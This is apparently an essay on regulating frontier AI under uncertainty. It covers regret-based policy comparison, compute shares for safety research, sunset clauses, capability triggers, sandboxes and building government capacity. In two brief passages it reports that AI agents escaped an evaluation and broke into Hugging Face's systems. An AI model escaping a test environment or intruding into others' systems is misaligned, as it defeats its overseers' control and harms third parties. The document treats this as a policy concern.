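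The baseline numbers mostly come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from Gan's own assumptions. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control. It devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. These figures describe one scenario and are not estimates. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 percent.

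In the main case, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during those 18 months. If customers give up computing power at a constant rate, the share used for safety research can rise from 5 to about 14.8 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to about 58 percent. Devoting more of the computing power to safety early on reduces the risk to 51 percent, because early discoveries make every later stage safer.

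In practice, the regulator would not know how productive safety research was. Gan therefore tests 13 versions of how it might work, and looks for one constant division of computing power that is affordable in all of them and keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can be. Regret is the extra risk compared with the best division the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. If customers can use the computing power that capability research eventually frees, the best constant division is 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers.

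| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk under the commitment | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Also speeds up capabilities | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Becomes more productive as computing grows, and also speeds up capabilities | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |

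In the ten versions where safety work does not speed up capabilities, not knowing how it works adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the risk, at any of the service limits Gan tested. Any given division affects customers the same way in all ten, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions meet the service limit, and the best of these is nearly the same each time. If safety work advances capabilities, customers get better models sooner, and a regulator who knew this could allow more safety research within the same limit.

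Learning whether safety work advances capabilities would therefore reduce this regulator's largest regret from 5.90 to zero, while learning whether safety work is productive would leave it at 5.90. This is a good reason to study how much safety methods help developers build stronger models, although Gan assumes the regulator could learn the answer for free and with certainty.

The risk can be high even when regret is small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the regulator makes the best possible choice, so its regret is zero, but the risk is still almost 97 percent.

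Measuring regret in percentage points can also make large differences look small when the risk is near 100 percent. In the last row, the commitment reduces the risk by less than one percentage point but raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 130. Gan acknowledges that a different measure could change which rule looks best.

The result also depends on the company obeying the regulator and the regulator being able to tell safety work from capability work. Companies do not yet keep good enough records for a regulator to do this. For example, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety, but it based that estimate on best-effort labels for a single week.

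Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power depends on how much of the company's computing power capability research uses. At the main service limit, Gan finds that capability research should contribute if its share is more than 64 percent. If its share is less than 42 percent, customers should provide all the computing power that is given up. Anthropic's accounts indicate that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be above or below 64 percent.

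*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, considers when to pause capability research if nobody knows how much safety researchers will learn each month. A regulator who knows only the minimum researchers could learn can plan the pause around that figure, because it is the worst case. Under some conditions, starting the pause later is better than starting at once or not pausing at all. But a regulator who overestimates the minimum could choose the wrong time.

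### How the list of options can change the answer

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the other policies has the smallest largest regret. Suppose someone adds a complete pause on frontier AI to the first example, with losses of 5, 60 and 90. The smallest possible loss when severe risk comes soon falls from 20 to 5, which raises the disclosure law's largest regret from 30 to 45. Licensing's largest regret is still 40, which is now the smallest. The pause's own largest regret is 90, far higher than either.

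Decision theorists call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives. It gives supporters of licensing a reason to propose an extreme bill they do not expect to pass. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could affect an analysis this way even if its sponsors are sincere.

Someone who favours minimax regret could reply that the pause is relevant because it shows how much harm the government could have prevented. That is reasonable only if Congress might pass it. Comparing policies by expected loss avoids this problem, because adding the pause does not change the expected loss of the other policies, but this method requires probabilities.

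Leaving a policy out of the comparison can matter just as much under any of these rules. If a committee compares licensing only with having no law, licensing wins easily, and the committee never learns that a disclosure law might do better. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends that experts, officials and the public work out solutions together. A wider group is less likely to overlook a good policy, though its members may still disagree about which policies to compare.

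Lempert and colleagues point out other faults in minimax regret. It gives a view the same weight whether one person or a million people hold it, and it can give far too much weight to unlikely disasters. Suppose the disclosure law's first loss is 65 and severe risk soon has only a 1 percent chance, with the other two futures equally likely. Licensing is still the minimax regret choice, although its expected loss is about 35, compared with 13 for the disclosure law. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret as one way to compare policies and also examine the futures in which a favoured policy would do badly.

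The information that officials receive can also determine their choice. *Identification Design* (2025) proves that, in a standard model of choosing between treatments, someone who controls which data the decision-maker sees can make any treatment minimize the largest regret, using only data consistent with the truth. This should worry anyone who relies on AI companies for evidence. The result no longer holds if the decision-maker can choose between treatments at random. A legislature is unlikely to choose laws at random, but a regulator could randomly select which companies to audit more closely each year, and could pay independent evaluators to collect evidence that the companies did not choose.

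## Laws designed to be revised

Better evidence helps a government only if it can still change its laws. Legislators can make that easier by giving a law an expiry date, letting officials update its definitions, making duties depend on test results, or leaving the details to a code of practice. They can also postpone most rules and first build the government's ability to write and enforce them. These approaches make mistakes easier to correct, but people have less reason to plan around a rule they expect to change.

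### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents can therefore end the law by blocking its renewal, rather than having to win a vote to repeal it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft that its sponsors later broke up, relied heavily on sunset clauses. A three-year limit applied to the transparency duties, the audits, the preemption of state law and the section that gave CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a basis in statute. The whistleblower protections had no expiry date. Employees would have had fewer violations of federal AI law to report once the transparency duties ended, but the draft also protected the kinds of disclosure that federal employees can make, including reports of serious dangers to public safety.

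The draft gave developers up to a year to publish a framework and hire a licensed verification organization, so its main duties might have lasted only two years. The table shows what would have happened if it had become law on January 1, 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | CAISI must be ready to receive incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for frameworks and for hiring verification organizations; CAISI's first report to Congress |
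| January 1, 2029 | CAISI's second report |
| January 1, 2030 | CAISI's third report is due; the duties and preemption expire |

Only the second report could have covered a full year of frameworks and audits before Congress had to decide on renewal. A company that disliked the audits could have done the minimum for two years and lobbied against extending them.

In an article that DLA Piper quotes, the sponsors said they wanted a policy "built to last". But a question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) presents the expiry of preemption as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". Congress could achieve both aims by using the deadline to improve the law and then renewing it.

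The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows that a temporary law can become almost permanent. It limited total compensation for a nuclear reactor accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would pay about $60 million and the government the rest. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, expecting insurers to know enough about reactors by then to take on more of the risk. Congress has instead renewed the law repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it moved the expiration date to 2065.

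Congress used some of the renewals to improve the law. In 1975 it began to replace the government's money with payments that all reactor owners would make after an accident, and in 1988 it raised the total available to about $7 billion. But the expiry date never much threatened existing reactors, because they stayed covered when the law lapsed, as it did in 1987. The House draft also contained a liability shield, which would have protected verification organizations from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited, and so given them a strong reason to lobby for renewal.

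Other expiry dates have had mixed results. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Between 1976 and 1981, about 36 states passed laws that would close many agencies unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. By 1990, about a dozen of them had repealed or suspended the reviews. Texas kept its reviews and has abolished around 40 agencies outright, though it has renewed most of those it reviewed. These cases cannot reliably show how often temporary AI laws would be renewed, because legislators choose which laws to make temporary and often choose ones they already doubt.

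A sunset clause can also end a law that most legislators want to keep. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed in September 2025, and that November Congress revived it for only a few months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections helped delay a longer renewal. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the House draft that would have made most frontier AI rules temporary would also have extended this law to 2035.

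Because the safety duties and preemption would expire on the same schedule, companies would risk losing their protection from state laws, and supporters of regulation would risk losing the audits. If both expired, California could presumably enforce SB 53 again, as long as the law was still on its books. But Congress could also renew preemption without the duties, leaving no federal or state rules on how companies develop frontier models.

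### Letting officials update definitions

The European Commission can change the AI Act's main compute threshold without a new statute, for example when better algorithms make it outdated. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change, normally within three months. The Act also requires regular reviews of the whole law. But officials may not use such a power, and by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update.

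California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature must pass an amendment for them to take effect. The House draft would have given CAISI a similar task and required it to consult academics and open-source developers. Limiting officials to advice leaves the decision with elected legislators, but they can ignore the advice, and companies can lobby against each amendment.

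Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds to exempt developers the law covered unnecessarily, but only Congress could lower them to cover a smaller developer with a dangerous model. This gives smaller companies more certainty, but the public bears more of the risk if the original thresholds are too high.

The same problem could have arisen with SB 1047's cost test. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run for R1's base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the cost test would have required another bill. An earlier version would have let a regulator update the definition of a covered model, and Winter and Bullock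 think legislators probably added the fixed test to reassure start-ups.

In the DeepSeek example, lowering the cost threshold alone would not have covered the company's model. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training the base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶. A regulator would have had to lower both thresholds, which would also have covered many other developers.

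Even flexible laws contain some choices that officials cannot change. The Commission can update thresholds, but it cannot make the AI Act regulate companies instead of models. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that it is better to regulate companies, the EU will need to amend the Act. Wider powers would make such corrections easier but would also leave important decisions to unelected officials. Winter and Bullock note that the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much of this power Congress can give to agencies.

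The House draft included a way to replace outdated tests as well as definitions. An organization applying for a verification licence would have had to explain how it would keep its methods up to date. CAISI would have had to revoke the licence if technological change made those methods obsolete. This would have kept the first accepted test from becoming permanent, as long as CAISI had staff who could recognize when it had stopped working.

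### Duties that depend on what a model can do

Legislators can write an "if-then" rule, which imposes a duty only once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. The rule does not burden developers of weaker models, and legislators do not have to predict when the ability will appear.

The EU's stricter tier already depends on capability in principle. The AI Act applies it to models with "high-impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, so it does not go out of date as a fixed number does. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon could stop meeting the definition once better models are released, even though it would be no less dangerous.

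American laws mostly let the company choose the trigger. Under SB 53, a large developer can set a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach, or openly change the threshold when a model gets close.

The House draft also gave outside verification organizations a role. If new abilities invalidated an organization's earlier approval of a developer's safeguards, the organization would have had seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would have had another seven days to respond. Within 21 days of the organization's report, the developer would have had to describe any corrective steps it had taken. The draft did not automatically require the developer to take such steps or pause the model, but CAISI could have written rules on when corrective action was required.

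Any capability trigger depends on the accuracy of its test. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test identifies 80 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 8 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and miss 2 dangerous ones. Requiring further investigation of a flagged model would be reasonable, but a long ban would usually fall on a harmless one. If regulators raise the threshold for flagging a model to reduce false alarms, they will probably miss more dangerous models.

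A trigger can also come too late. If the government needs two years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, a rule that requires this work to begin when a model becomes dangerous leaves two years without proper supervision.

### Codes of practice and sandboxes

A legislature can write a broad duty into law and leave the details to a document that officials can replace more easily, as the EU did with its Code of Practice. Experts drew up the Code with companies and other groups. A company can follow the Code to show that it meets its legal duties, but if it refuses, it must show this another way. If evaluators find a better test, the EU can update the Code without amending the AI Act.

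Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* how regulators could learn from this arrangement. They use "Coleman's bathtub", a diagram from sociology that links society-wide changes to the behaviour of individuals. Developers have to work out what the AI Act's general wording means for their own systems. One company's experience is too limited to justify changing the law, so regulators and standards bodies collect evidence from many companies and pass it to the Commission, which can then revise the rules.

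For example, several developers might find that a recommended test gives different results depending on how they phrase the questions. The AI Office could then revise its guidance on that test. If the developers' experience revealed a problem with the Act itself, the Commission could propose an amendment.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary for this kind of learning, because nobody has to work out what a rule means if officials have already fixed every detail. They also cite surveys in which uncertainty made companies hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared to comply. Their argument does not show how much uncertainty is useful. A large developer can afford lawyers to deal with an unclear rule, while a small one may simply avoid the work it covers.

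Another problem is that the AI Office advises companies, enforces the rules for general-purpose models and reports on how the rules are working, all from within the Commission. A developer may be reluctant to tell the office that a safeguard keeps failing if the same office can seek a fine.

Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, partly solve this. The AI Act requires every member state to provide one. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act, but it is still liable for harm to others. The regulator sees how the rules work in practice and can pass on what it learns.

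Sandboxes suit a medical or hiring system better than they suit research on catastrophic risk. A national regulator may not have the staff or computing power to supervise a frontier model. A legal agreement also cannot contain a model. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to be a controlled test. A frontier sandbox would therefore need strict technical isolation, and regulators would have to check that the isolation worked before relaxing any rules.

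### Building government capacity first

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and quickly prepare to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality" and base it on four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
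- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should manage them.
- A technology with such important military as well as civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the ability to provide that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives.

The fourth assumption separates this approach from waiting. If a government could hire experts and write good rules in a month, it would lose little by doing nothing until the danger was clear.

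Winter and Bullock recommend that companies publish information that is safe to share and report more sensitive details privately to the government. Independent auditors would later check whether companies kept their promises and whether those promises were good enough. Winter and Bullock also want stronger whistleblower protection, voluntary security standards for AI companies, and channels through which governments and developers can share information about risks. They would let officials update the definition of a frontier model, and would have Congress preempt state laws only after deciding what federal rule should replace them.

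Hiring matters most to them. They report that the UK's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. The House draft partly addressed these concerns by authorizing $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and letting it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. But the draft would also have ended CAISI's statutory basis after three years, and an expert with a secure industry job might not leave it for an office that could soon close.

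Winter and Bullock say governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost of a measure, but that depends on how much the measure would help. To break even, a $1 billion programme with a 5 percent chance of working has to prevent $20 billion of expected harm if it works. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, it would have to cut the probability by 2 percentage points, a large reduction. For one that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, 0.02 points would be enough.

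Winter and Bullock prefer preparation to early restrictions partly because they think regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". Their main evidence is that Congress passes few laws. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so they expect a broad preemption law would be hard to reverse. The evidence on other statutes supports a narrower claim, that governments often revise laws but seldom go back to having none. Winter and Bullock can reasonably argue that new agencies and reporting duties would be useful in many possible futures, but these could also be hard to undo.

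Critics could object that radical optionality suits the AI industry, since it would make taxpayers pay most of the costs and would postpone the rules that companies most dislike. Winter and Bullock say that some leading companies have asked for audits, and that under President Biden industry did not oppose the basic idea of reporting to the government. Industry support does not make a policy bad, and an audit of whether safeguards are adequate could be demanding. The objection is more serious if legislators pass a light reporting law and then treat the problem as solved. Winter and Bullock advise people who want stricter rules to support their measures and keep campaigning. That advice makes sense only if the light law does not replace a stronger one.

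Deciding when the government should act is harder, as a reader commented on the shorter version of the essay that Bullock (2026) published in July. The essay says the government should be ready to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but people may disagree about when that is. In the Hugging Face attack that same month, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems. Some people might see this as clear evidence that regulation is needed, while others would see a badly run test. Waiting is also risky because, by Winter and Bullock's own figure, Congress passes so few laws that it may fail to pass one when the need is clear. Congress could authorize action in advance, but it would then have to choose a trigger and rely on an imperfect test.

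Winter and Bullock acknowledge that governments could also abuse new powers. They describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. For that reason, they do not recommend wider emergency powers. Information about models is harder to misuse than the power to shut down a company, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies that collect it.

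This caution could leave a government aware of an imminent danger but without the emergency powers to stop it. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would fill that gap, but a future administration could use it against a company it disliked. Time limits on each order would reduce the damage from abuse, though officials could try to renew an order repeatedly.

### What a changeable rule costs researchers

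Rules that are easy to change give people less reason to invest in following them well. Suppose it costs an evaluation company $150,000 to train an auditor. If audits will be compulsory for ten years, the company needs to recover $15,000 a year. If the requirement may end after two years, as it could have under the House draft, the company needs to recover $75,000 a year. It will have to charge much more, train fewer people, or hire auditors from other fields who know less about AI.

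Long research programmes face a bigger problem. A student who began a five-year doctorate on auditing the day the House draft became law would finish two years after the law expired. The student could still do useful work, but would be relying on Congress to renew the law or on companies to want audits without it.

A hypothetical example compares this loss with the benefit of correcting mistakes. A good audit rule does 10 units of good a year if evaluators expect it to last, but only 7 if they fear it will soon end, because they then train fewer people and develop weaker tests. A bad rule does 10 units of harm a year. A good rule stays in force for ten years whether the law is durable or revisable. Legislators repeal a bad rule after three years if the law is revisable, but it stays in force for all ten if the law is durable.

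| Type of law | Total if the rule is good | Total if the rule is bad | Expected total with a 60% chance it is good | Expected total with an 80% chance it is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | +100 | −100 | +20 | +60 |
| Revisable | +70 | −30 | +30 | +50 |

The durable law is better only if the rule has a more than 70 percent chance of being good. If legislators would fail to repeal a bad revisable law half the time, that threshold falls to about 54 percent, because the revisable law would lack the benefits of a lasting rule and would not reliably be corrected. A law with an expiry date that Congress always extends without a proper review could be worse than an ordinary law, since researchers would face uncertainty with no benefit to the public.

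Some duties lose more of their effect than others when they are temporary. A company can report incidents with engineers it already employs, so a temporary reporting rule might work almost as well as a permanent one. A temporary duty to do evaluation research loses more, because the research needs specialized staff and may take years to produce a reliable method.

Legislators can reduce the loss by keeping the requirement for evidence in place while letting the methods change. Since 1962, the FDA has changed what it accepts as evidence under American drug law, while the statute's basic requirement has stayed the same. Companies could therefore invest in clinical trials without knowing exactly which trials the agency would want decades later.

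A frontier AI law could similarly require independent evaluation permanently but have officials review the approved tests every year or two, giving evaluators enough notice to prepare for changes. Evaluators could then train people to design experiments and look for hidden abilities, knowing that those skills would remain useful when a particular test changed. Researchers who had spent years on a single test could still lose their work, but the law should not keep a test that no longer detects danger just to protect them.
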